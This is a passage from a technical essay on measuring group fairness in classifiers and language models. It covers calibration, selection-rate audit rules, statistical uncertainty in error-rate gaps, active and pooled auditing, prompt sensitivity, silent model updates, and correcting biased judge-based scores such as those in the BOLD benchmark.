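These arguments weaken the case for group calibration less than the case for equal error rates, but calibration guarantees less than it seems to. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to Black applicants and bases its scores only on postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can then reject creditworthy Black applicants because they live in areas with high default rates, which closely resembles the illegal practice of redlining.

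A prompted classifier could do something similar even if nobody intended to discriminate. If a prompt gives a model an applicant's address but not their repayment record, recalibrating the scores by race would not restore the missing information. Comparing the model's squared error or AUC with that of a model given the full record would reveal the problem.

Calibration also depends on the choice of groups. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but among defendants with a score of 7, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a 7 was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Lily Hu's argument that everyone belongs to many groups, and that only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for all of them. Calibration by race alone therefore can't ensure that a score means the same thing for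 any two people, and multicalibration only reduces this problem.

*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration isn't necessary. It says that people don't treat a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as proof of unfair bias, so it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Long's example of the score of 8 seems to answer this well when a decision-maker applies one threshold and doesn't know that the score is wrong. The paper's argument is stronger when the decision-maker knows about the error and can correct for it.

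For most prompted classifiers, calibration and error rates serve different purposes. A score that a moderator or lender reads as a probability should be calibrated in each group. Error rates show how mistakes are distributed across groups, and a gap between groups needs an explanation. If differences in base rates and the spread of risk fully explain the gap, closing it will usually make something else worse. If part of the gap comes from poor labels, missing information or misread language, fixing those problems can both improve accuracy and shrink the gap.

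### What current rules compare

The best-known legal measures of disparity use neither error rates nor calibration. Under US disparate impact law, as Corbett-Davies and Goel described it in 2018, courts consider whether a practice that has a worse effect on a protected group is justified. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a high school diploma requirement for promotion that excluded far more Black employees than white employees and had little to do with job performance. The same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for the job.

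Employers and software developers often test for such effects with the four-fifths rule, which flags a group if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that this is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it flags some acceptable practices and misses some harmful ones. In the toxicity example, a perfect filter would leave up 90% of the comments about A and 70% of those about B, a ratio of 0.78, so it would fail the test even though it makes no errors.

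New York City's Local Law 144 is also based on selection rates. It requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each category that scores above the median. The rules set no minimum ratio. They also don't require true labels, so an employer can publish a complete audit without knowing how often the tool rejects suitable candidates from any group.

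The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes many systems used in hiring and credit scoring as high risk, and requires their providers to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Providers must also document accuracy, including for the specific groups on which they intend the system to be used. The Act doesn't specify which measures to compare, whether selection rates, error rates or calibration, and it sets no limit on the size of a gap.

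## How certain a measured gap is

The toxicity filter's FPRs of 5% for comments about A and 15% for comments about B come from 900 and 700 harmless comments. A different sample would have given slightly different rates. With rates p and n harmless comments in each group, the standard error of the gap is

SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ].

The standard error of the gap here is 1.53 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for the 10-point gap is about 7 to 13 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

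The equal FNRs are much less certain. The filter missed 20% of the toxic comments about each group, but with only 100 such comments about A and 300 about B, the interval for the FNR gap runs from −9 to +9 points. The filter could therefore be noticeably worse at catching abuse of one group.

The formula is unreliable when errors are very rare. If a filter marks none of 30 harmless comments, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but an exact 95% interval for the FPR reaches 11.6%. Auditors should use exact intervals for small groups. Neither the formula nor an exact interval accounts for mistakes in the true labels, which could have moved the gap from 10 points to 5.5 in the earlier example.

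### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can also work out in advance how many cases would be enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)².

Telling an FPR of 5% from one of 7% takes about 2,200 harmless comments in each group. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number.

Only harmless comments count towards the 2,200, so with base rates of 10% and 30%, the auditor needs about 2,440 comments about A and 3,140 about B. The FNR is harder to measure because only toxic comments count. Telling an FNR of 20% from one of 22% takes about 6,500 toxic comments per group. Only a tenth of the comments about A are toxic, so the auditor would have to label about 65,000 comments about A. The number of examples of the rarer class in the smallest group usually limits how precise an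 audit can be, and the total size of the test set is a poor guide to that number. Auditors can use another classifier to find more toxic comments, but it tends to find the obvious ones, which probably makes the measured FNR too low.

A finding of "no significant gap" may therefore mean only that the group was small. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) audited risk models on synthetic patient records, grouping the patients in 15 ways, such as by insurance or income. The number of diseases with a significant gap correlated with the size of the gap at 0.56. Dividing each gap by the smallest one that the audit could reliably detect raised the correlation to 0.78. Publishing the smallest detectable gap would help readers interpret a finding of no significant gap. In the running example, it is about 4 points for the FPR and 13 for the FNR.

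### The largest of many gaps

Suppose a filter has an FPR of exactly 10% for each of ten groups, and an auditor tests it on 100 harmless comments about each group. The measured rates will vary around 10% with a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the auditor subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, the expected gap is about 9 points even though the true gap is zero, because this comparison selects the groups with the largest chance errors in each direction. With 1,000 harmless comments per group, the expected gap would be about 3 points.

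In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found the same upward bias in all six summary measures they examined, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. An auditor who compares 40 language groups with 15 age groups could conclude that the classifier is less fair across languages than across ages just because the language groups are smaller and there are more of them.

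The variance of the rates across groups is the easiest of the six to correct. On average,

measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error,

so the auditor can subtract the last term. In the ten-group example, the measured variance averages 0.0009 and the squared standard error is also 0.0009, which correctly leaves about zero.

The usual way to put an interval around the corrected variance is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result each time. The data already contain sampling noise and each new sample adds more, so the auditor has to subtract nearly twice as much as in the single correction. Lum and colleagues call this the double-corrected estimator. In simulations with 100 groups whose true rates were equal, 95% intervals never contained the true value with no correction or a single correction, but contained it more than 99% of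 the time with the double correction. When the true rates differed, the intervals contained the true value 10% to 15% of the time without correction and 93% to 95% of the time with the double correction.

The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census data and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences for both, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The oldest age group had only about 15 people in the test set.

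Testing every pair of groups causes a similar problem. Of the 105 pairs among fifteen groups, about five will look significantly different at the 5% level even if the classifier treats every group alike. The simplest adjustment divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The auditor then reports that gap and every gap with a smaller p-value, and can expect at most about 5% of the reported gaps to be false alarms. Roy and colleagues used this method.

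Another approach is to pool information across groups, as statisticians do when they combine medical trials. Each group's estimated rate moves towards the overall rate, and moves further if it comes from few cases. Suppose the overall FPR is 10% and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a group with 100 harmless comments has a measured FPR of 16%, its standard error is also about 3 points, so the pooled estimate is 13%, halfway between the measured and overall rates. With 1,000 harmless comments it would be about 15.5%. Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they can hide a truly high error rate in a small group. Publishing the raw counts next to them lets readers see how far each estimate moved. If one group stands out, the most convincing check is to collect new cases about that group and measure its rate again.

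### Choosing the next query

Auditors of a commercial model pay for each call and may face limits on how many they can make. Active auditing tries to reduce the number by using the answers so far to choose the next question. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, developed a method called BAFA that estimates the difference between two groups' AUCs. It works as follows:

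1. Get the audited model's scores for a small, balanced set of comments.
2. Train two small language models to reproduce those scores within a set tolerance. Train one to make the AUC gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. Treat the two gaps as the ends of an interval, with the midpoint as the estimate.
4. Query the audited model on the comments where the two small models disagree most.
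5. Repeat from step 2 until the interval is narrow enough.

The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error over 20 trials below a target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random from each group. The method in the middle column uses the two small models but still draws its queries this way.

| Test | Target error in AUC gap | BAFA | Small models, stratified queries | Stratified sampling alone |
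|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Civil Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| BiasBios | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| BiasBios | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

In the first row, stratified sampling needed 41 times as many queries as BAFA. Most of that reduction came from the small models, and actively choosing the queries contributed a further factor of about three. The query count for stratified sampling is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652.

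The Civil Comments test was unusually favourable to BAFA. It audited a small classifier that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately biased by flipping training labels, which produced an AUC gap of about 0.14. The BiasBios test used GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model with gaps of 0.02 to 0.045, and is a better guide for anyone auditing a prompted classifier. On that test, BAFA needed about a fifth as many queries to reach the stricter target, but did worse than simple sampling for roughly the first hundred queries.

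An auditor doesn't know the true error, so has to stop when the interval is narrow. On Civil Comments the interval contained the true gap at least 95% of the time. It did so less often for GPT-4.1 mini, which the small models imitated less well. BAFA also needs true labels and groups for the cases it chooses from, so it reduces calls to the model but not the raters' work, which often costs more. An AUC gap doesn't measure how many harmless comments a filter removes at its actual threshold. Hartmann and colleagues say the approach could extend to FPR gaps, but they didn't test this.

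Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, study active auditing of the largest gap in selection rates among many groups. Their method compares the groups without reconstructing the whole model, which a company might not allow. They also prove that a modified version still works when the model's owner alters some answers to hide a gap, as long as the chance of altering each answer stays below one half. The modified version needs some extra queries.

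### Pooling counts between auditors

Several organisations may each hold a few hundred sensitive records that they can't share. They can still audit a model together, because error rates need only counts. Suppose two auditors divide the comments in the running example:

| | Harmless comments about A | Harmless comments about B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 24 of 100 marked | 96 of 400 marked | 0 points |
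| Auditor 2 | 21 of 800 marked | 9 of 300 marked | 0.4 points |
| Sum | 45 of 900 marked | 105 of 700 marked | 10 points |

Averaging the auditors' gaps gives 0.2 points, while adding their counts before computing the gap gives the true 10 points. The results differ because the first auditor's comments are much harder to classify and most of them are about B. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding counts for this reason. The separate rows are still worth keeping because they suggest that the kind of comment explains most of the gap.

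Pooling makes cheating easy because nobody can check another auditor's records. In the example, a third auditor could report 1,400 invented harmless comments about B, none of them marked. B's FPR would fall to 105/2,100, or 5%, and the gap would disappear. Biswas and colleagues simulated such cheating with 20 honest auditors and a model that marked comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at rates that differed by 23 percentage points. Two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model pass as fair.

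An honest auditor who works with an unusual population also reports unusual numbers, so discarding unusual reports is a poor defence. Biswas and colleagues instead split the audit into rounds with a fixed number of queries and give less weight to auditors whose counts don't fit their own earlier counts. In simulations where dishonest auditors didn't coordinate, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Verdicts on models close to the limit were harder to protect because a small distortion can change them. An auditor who told the same lie in every round would presumably pass the consistency check, although the fixed number of queries would limit the damage.

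### Repeated runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same comment, so auditors often run it several times. Repeated runs provide no information about other comments. An auditor who counted ten runs on 700 comments as 7,000 comments would therefore make the interval for the 10-point gap too narrow, at about 9–11 points instead of 7–13.

The benefit of repetition depends on where the variation comes from. Let s be the chance that the filter marks a given harmless comment. With k runs on n comments, the squared standard error of the FPR is

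[ variance of s between comments + (average of s(1 − s)) / k ] / n.

If every harmless comment about B had a 15% chance of being marked in each run, ten runs would reduce the standard error of B's FPR from 1.35 points to 0.43. If the filter marked exactly the same 105 comments in every run, ten runs would leave the standard error at 1.35 points. To get a correct bootstrap interval, the auditor should resample whole comments, keeping all the runs of each comment together.

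Setting the temperature to 0 makes runs more consistent but doesn't always make them identical. *Instability Floors* (2026) measured how much repeated runs of medical AI agents disagreed. Disagreement fell to zero for three small open models, but for a model on a commercial server it fell only from 0.100 to 0.024. The server groups requests into batches, and the size of a batch can slightly change the order of the arithmetic, which is sometimes enough to change a verdict.

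An identity-swap test also needs repeated runs as a baseline, because a model can change its judgement even when the input stays the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5.41% of its judgements after a swap and 1.33% when the same input was repeated. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% after a swap and 9.00% on a repeat. Although DeepSeek-R1 changed twice as many judgements after a swap, it showed less evidence of bias because its rate rose only 1.88 percentage points above the baseline, compared with 4.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.

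### Prompt wording and answer format

Repeating the same prompt can't show how much a result depends on that prompt. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5, on questions from two bias benchmarks. They presented the answer options in 11 formats, such as lettered, numbered or bulleted lists, and asked for the reason either before or after the answer. They ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

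Format usually mattered more than the differences between runs. For a typical model and category, it accounted for 55% to 61% of the variance in scores on BBQ, the benchmark about stereotypes, and for 85% to 90% on the other benchmark. These shares can be high even when scores barely change, but some scores changed a lot. On BBQ questions about sexual orientation, the absolute value of GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score ranged from 0.005 to 0.145, where 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum. An auditor using the same questions could have found the model almost unbiased or clearly biased. These results are for bias scores rather than error rates, so FPR gaps may be more or less sensitive to format.

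Changes in prompt wording have also changed the size of gaps in decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) lists one model's acceptance rates under four prompts. The model accepted 53.8% of men and 63.3% of women under the first prompt, a gap of 9.6 points, and 62.1% of men and 65.0% of women under the fourth, a gap of 2.9 points. The rates appear to come from about 240 decisions per gender, so some of the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

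*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found steadier results when it tried two paraphrases of the prompt on models that classify pictures. Gaps between groups were broadly consistent in most cases and changed a lot in only a few, such as Qwen2.5-VL's judgements of whether people had wavy hair.

The order of the options can change a gap even if it affects every comment equally. In the earlier example with equal AUCs, none of the four harmless comments about A passed the threshold of 0.5, but two of the four about B did, with scores of 0.55 and 0.65. If listing "harmless" first lowers the log-odds of "toxic" by 0.5 for every comment, the comment that scored 0.55 drops below the threshold, and the gap in false positive rates falls from 50 to 25 points. Averaging the scores over both orders, as Cruz and colleagues did, removes much of this effect,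 but the result then describes the averaged system, so a platform that uses only one order needs an audit of that order.

The same distinction applies to prompt wording. If a platform has a fixed prompt, the auditor should test that prompt, and the gaps under other prompts matter only if the platform might change it. To support a claim about a model in general, the auditor needs to test a range of prompts. The auditor should choose them before seeing any results, run all of them on the same cases, and publish each gap or at least the median and the range. Reporting only the prompt with the largest gap would exaggerate the problem, just as reporting only the largest gap among ten groups would.

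Testing two prompts on the same cases also makes it easier to tell whether they really differ, because the difficulty of the cases cancels out. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* used this method and estimated that Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants rose by 1.8 to 6.1 points (95% interval) after a definition was added to the prompt.

### When the model changes

A provider can change a model after an audit without changing the model's name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. GPT-4.1 received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026, under a name that is supposed to refer to one fixed version. In the first audit, founders with French names got more money than those with white American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. A year later that advantage had disappeared,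 and the advantage of an elite university had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations.

Taken together, the nine effects in the audit had changed significantly, but no single change was significant in the strictest test, which accounts for there being only 36 founder names. The 2025 audit also didn't record which version had answered, so the evidence that the model changed while its name stayed the same is good but not conclusive. Effects can also change over a much shorter interval. Between September and October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, which was significant even in the strictest test.

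Replacing a model can reduce bias in one outcome and increase it in another. With DeepSeek V3.1, founders from elite universities were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding. With its successor, V4 Pro, they were 33 points more likely, but the gap in amounts among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

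New York City accepts a bias audit for up to a year, but none of the providers in Facchini's study promises a year's notice of changes. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and announced the change in its changelog but not in the model's replies. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that compliance documents may therefore describe a different model from the one in use. Facchini recommends that every reply identify the version that produced it, and that a change of version trigger a new audit. Until providers do this, an auditor can at least publish the date, exact model name and settings, and regularly rerun a fixed set of cases.

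*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) describes how an audit can underestimate the growth of a gap after a model update. Suppose the old model's true positive rate is 50% in both groups, and the new model's is 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 2,000 positive cases in the first group and 500 in the second, the old model's measured gap is 2 points on average, because the gap is an absolute value and chance differences in either direction make it positive. The new model's gap is large enough that this barely affects its average, so the measured increase is only about 3 points on average.

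Averaging over more months doesn't help, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. In simulations of this case over ten periods, a standard bootstrap interval contained the true value of 5 points only 12% of the time. More than half of the intervals correctly indicated an increase, and none indicated a decrease. Ceross and Zhu advise auditors to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, and to report each group's rates as well as the gap.

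One of their examples, on predicting employment from census records, shows why the separate rates matter. Regular updates reduced the average FPR gap between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the FPR for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When Ceross and Zhu weighted each record by the number of people it represents, the gap grew by 0.5 points instead, and the FPR for Black people rose by 1.1 points.

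## Bias benchmarks for generated text and the classifiers inside them

Researchers have built benchmarks to test whether language models write worse things about some groups than about others. These benchmarks give a model the beginnings of many sentences, have it finish them, and compare the results between groups. Paying people to read tens of thousands of sentences is expensive, so a classifier usually scores them. If the classifier makes more mistakes on text about one group, as the toxicity filter in the running example does, the benchmark can show a bias that the model doesn't have.

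### How BOLD works

The Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset (*BOLD*; Dhamala, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is a popular bias benchmark for generated text. It consists of 23,679 prompts, each the first six to nine words of a sentence in English Wikipedia.

| Domain | Groups | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 18 | 10,195 | "A flight nurse is a registered" |
| Race | 4 | 7,657 | "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able" |
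| Gender | 2 | 3,204 | "It wasn't until 1962 that Alice Faye" |
| Political ideology | 12 | 1,984 | "The core principle of council communism" |
| Religion | 7 | 639 | "As a religion, Islam emphasizes the" |

The gender prompts are all about actors, so differences between men's and women's jobs don't affect the comparison. Dhamala and colleagues tested GPT-2, BERT and CTRL, all now many generations old. They had CTRL write in the style of Wikipedia and of two Reddit forums. They also scored the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison.

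BOLD's prompts, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able", have no correct ending. Without true labels, the benchmark has no confusion matrix of its own and can only compare how often the outputs about each group are toxic or negative. As with flag rates, a gap between groups may reflect the subject matter rather than bias. For example, Dhamala and colleagues include fascism among the ideologies but don't treat negative text about it as bias.

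### The five metrics

For sentiment, BOLD uses VADER, a program that combines a list of positive and negative words with rules about context. VADER gives each text a score from −1 to 1, and BOLD counts the text as positive if the score is above 0.5 and negative if it is below −0.5. For toxicity, BOLD uses a BERT classifier trained on online comments. It counts a text as toxic if the classifier assigns it any of six labels, such as "threat" or "insult".

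Psycholinguistic norms are ratings of the emotions that words convey, such as joy, anger and fear. BOLD averages these ratings over a text, giving more weight to words that convey stronger emotion. For the profession prompts, BOLD measures gender polarity, which is whether a text sounds male or female. The simplest version counts words such as "he" and "she". Two other versions also use words that are indirectly associated with a gender.

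The fifth metric, regard, measures whether a text makes people think better or worse of the person it describes. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because sentiment scores can miss this. For example, two sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. The researchers had GPT-2 continue phrases such as "The woman worked as", replaced the mention of the group with "XYZ", and asked three people to rate each result. They trained a BERT classifier on 212 of the rated sentences and tested it on 30. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 57% for the sentiment program VADER, but with so few test sentences its true accuracy could be from about 61% to 92%. The training data covered only men and women, Black and white people, and gay and straight people, so BOLD reports regard only for gender and for African and European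 Americans.

### Checking the metrics against people

Crowd workers labelled samples of the texts for three of the five metrics.

| Metric | Texts sampled | Accuracy against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gender polarity | 1,020 | 85% to 91%, depending on the version |
| Sentiment | 1,960 | 81% |
| Toxicity | 152 | 80% |

Dhamala and colleagues conclude that these metrics approximate human judgement well. But much of the accuracy on sentiment comes from neutral texts. The crowd workers agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels. For toxicity, the published percentages fit a confusion matrix with 39 true positives, 19 false negatives, 9 false positives and 73 true negatives, which gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 67% and an FPR of 11%.

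The published results don't give error rates for each group, which are needed to compare groups. Before scoring, Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of religions, ideologies and professions with "XYZ", so the classifiers couldn't react to the names themselves. The rest of the sentence can still reveal the group, and texts about one group may contain more of the language that the classifier misclassifies.

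### What BOLD found

For most professions, more texts were classed as male than as female. One version of the gender polarity metric classed 146 of GPT-2's texts about science and technology as male and 19 as female, but it classed 43 of the healthcare texts as male and 68 as female. Sentences from Wikipedia were skewed in similar ways.

Sentiment was negative in 6.9% of texts from prompts about men and 4.7% from prompts about women. But the texts about men also showed positive regard more often in every source, so the metrics don't agree on which gender the models treated worse. Among religious groups, negative sentiment was most common for atheism (13.2%) and Islam (10.4%). The results by race were as follows:

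| Prompts about | Negative sentiment | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 8.2% | 0.30% |
| European Americans | 7.5% | 0.19% |
| Hispanic and Latino Americans | 7.0% | 0.16% |
| Asian Americans | 4.9% | 0.08% |

Dhamala and colleagues describe a consistent bias against African Americans in sentiment, toxicity and regard. The evidence from regard is weak because the shares of texts with negative regard for African and European Americans never differed by more than 1.3 percentage points, and a slight difference in the classifier's error rates between the groups could produce a gap of that size. The toxicity rates are so low that a few false positives could also change the order of the groups.

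### A gap made by the filter

The earlier formula for flag rates also applies to a model's outputs. With the TPR in place of 1 − FNR, it is

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs about each group are toxic, and an auditor scores them with the toxicity filter, which has a TPR of 80% for both groups and FPRs of 5% for A and 15% for B. The measured rates are

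A: 0.80 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5%

B: 0.80 × 2% + 0.15 × 98% = 16.3%.

The model would seem to write toxic text about B two and a half times as often as about A, although the true rates are equal. A model that wrote nothing toxic would still have measured toxicity rates of 5% for A and 15% for B, so no improvement to the model could close the gap.

Real scorers may create similar gaps. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran the classifier toxic-bert on 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15, respectively. Without true labels, nobody can tell how much of this difference came from the classifier. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that Perspective API's toxicity scores varied with neutral descriptions of race and body type. It took this as a sign that such words elicit harmful text from language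 models, but the words themselves may have raised or lowered Perspective's scores.

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses this approach, comparing VADER sentiment and the share of toxic outputs between groups. Other benchmarks have replaced the older classifiers with language models. In *CEB* (2024), for example, GPT-4 rates the bias in each output from 0 to 99.

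### Correcting the measured rate

If the auditor knows the classifier's error rates for each group, they can recover the true rate. Rearranging the formula gives

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate,

and therefore

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two groups, this is

A: (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

B: (16.3% − 15%) / (80% − 15%) = 2%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that judge other models' answers. They show that it still works when the share of positives differs between the labelled examples and the outputs under test, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

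The correction matters most when the outcome is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer reviewers' comments made the same point. The judge was quite accurate, with a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%. With these error rates, a measured rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but one of 5% falls to about 2%.

### When the correction fails

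For rare outcomes, a small mistake in the FPR causes a large mistake in the result. If the auditor thought that the filter's FPR for B was 14%, the corrected rate would be 3.5% instead of 2%. With 16%, it would be 0.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the squared standard error of the corrected rate as

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where m is the measured rate over n outputs, t is the corrected rate, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and toxic examples with human labels. Scoring more outputs shrinks only the first term. If the FPRs come from the running example's 900 and 700 harmless comments, the 95% interval for the corrected gap is at least 4.4 points either way, however many outputs the auditor scores. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 20 times as many labelled harmless texts.

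When the TPR is close to the FPR, the small denominator magnifies errors in the measured rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found a difference of only 0.05 between them for a judge of whether code was correct. Dividing by 0.05 turns a 1-point error into a 20-point error.

The error rates must also come from texts like those under test. BOLD's toxicity classifier marked fewer than 0.5% of texts as toxic. With the TPR and FPR from the human check, the corrected rate is at most (0.5% − 11%) / (67% − 11%), or about −19%, which is impossible. The human-checked sample can't have been representative. A random sample of 152 texts would usually have contained at most one marked text, but this one had about 48. It probably included many borderline texts, on which the classifier makes more mistakes than usual.

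Finally, the correction can't help if the classifier flags nothing. With an FPR of zero, the formula gives a rate of zero, even if the classifier can't recognise the problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that only human labels can then put an upper limit on the true rate. This can happen when a popular model is used for the wrong task. In *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), the guardrail Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of zero on the BEC-Pro dataset, so it correctly flagged none of the biased sentences. Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, had an F1 of 0.92. If a benchmark used Llama Guard 3 to detect such sentences, every model would look unbiased.

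### Errors that differ between the groups compared

Using the same correction for every group can be worse than using none. Pooling the running example's comments gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 9.4%. Correcting with these rates changes the measured 6.5% for A to −4.1% and the measured 16.3% for B to 9.8%. The gap grows from 9.8 points to 13.9, although the true gap is zero.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a comparison of two models. Mistral Large judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions, and it judged Qwen's much more accurately. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind after a shared correction, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting each model separately avoided the false certainty,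 but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing TPR − FPR for each model compared and treating a clear difference between the values as a warning against a shared correction.

A scorer can look accurate overall and still distort a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied a scorer that detected when models made unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as invented films. Its overall F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate (FPR) ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. The scorer put the rate of unsupported claims 9.3 points higher when the user sounded certain than when the prompt was neutral. A second language model, which provided the reference labels, found a difference of only 2.3 points on the same cases. The FPR check used only 48 responses per prompt type, so some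 of that range could be due to chance, and no person checked the reference labels. Unequal FPRs can distort comparisons between demographic groups in the same way.

Equal error rates don't fully solve the problem either. If the filter had an FPR of 5% for both groups and the true rates were 2% and 6%, the measured gap would be 3 points instead of 4.

### Combining human labels with a judge

A more robust method is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the outputs about each group, and the auditor calculates

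human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in sample).

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. For the toxicity filter and a true rate of 2%, the best weights are about 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B, so the result for B would come almost entirely from the human labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

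Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a judge is too poor to use if the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is below 0.2. The toxicity filter's squared correlation is 0.18 for A and 0.06 for B, so an auditor would do about as well by having people read a sample. The filter is much less useful here than on the original comments because only 2% of the texts are toxic.

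Arawjo also found that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings. For many measures of agreement with human raters, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", presumably because even a small systematic error can look significant when a judge's scores have little random noise.

Using a stronger judge reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that changing the order of two answers reversed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger MiniMax models' verdicts. Majority votes among several judges helped less than expected because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including gender and race, and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several of them. Current models can also misread hostile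 text about particular groups, as *Same Sentence, Different Construct* showed for hatred of women. Multicalibrating the judge, as in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge*, is another option, but it also needs human labels.

### Whether benchmark scores predict fair classification

Someone choosing a model for a classification task can't assume that good scores on generation benchmarks mean it will classify fairly. A model that associates a group with violence might both write hostile text about the group and misread harmless text about it, but training it not to write hostile text doesn't necessarily change how it judges what other people write.

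The closest evidence comes from *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), in which Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from 2021. For models that could generate text, they measured how much the toxicity of their outputs on BOLD varied between groups. They also fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and measured how much the false positive rate varied between groups. They compared both results with a measure of how closely each model associates groups with toxic words, but they didn't correlate the two results with each other.

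For gender, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 with the BOLD results and 0.04 with the FPR results on one set of comments. If two quantities have correlations a and b with a third, their correlation with each other can't exceed

ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)],

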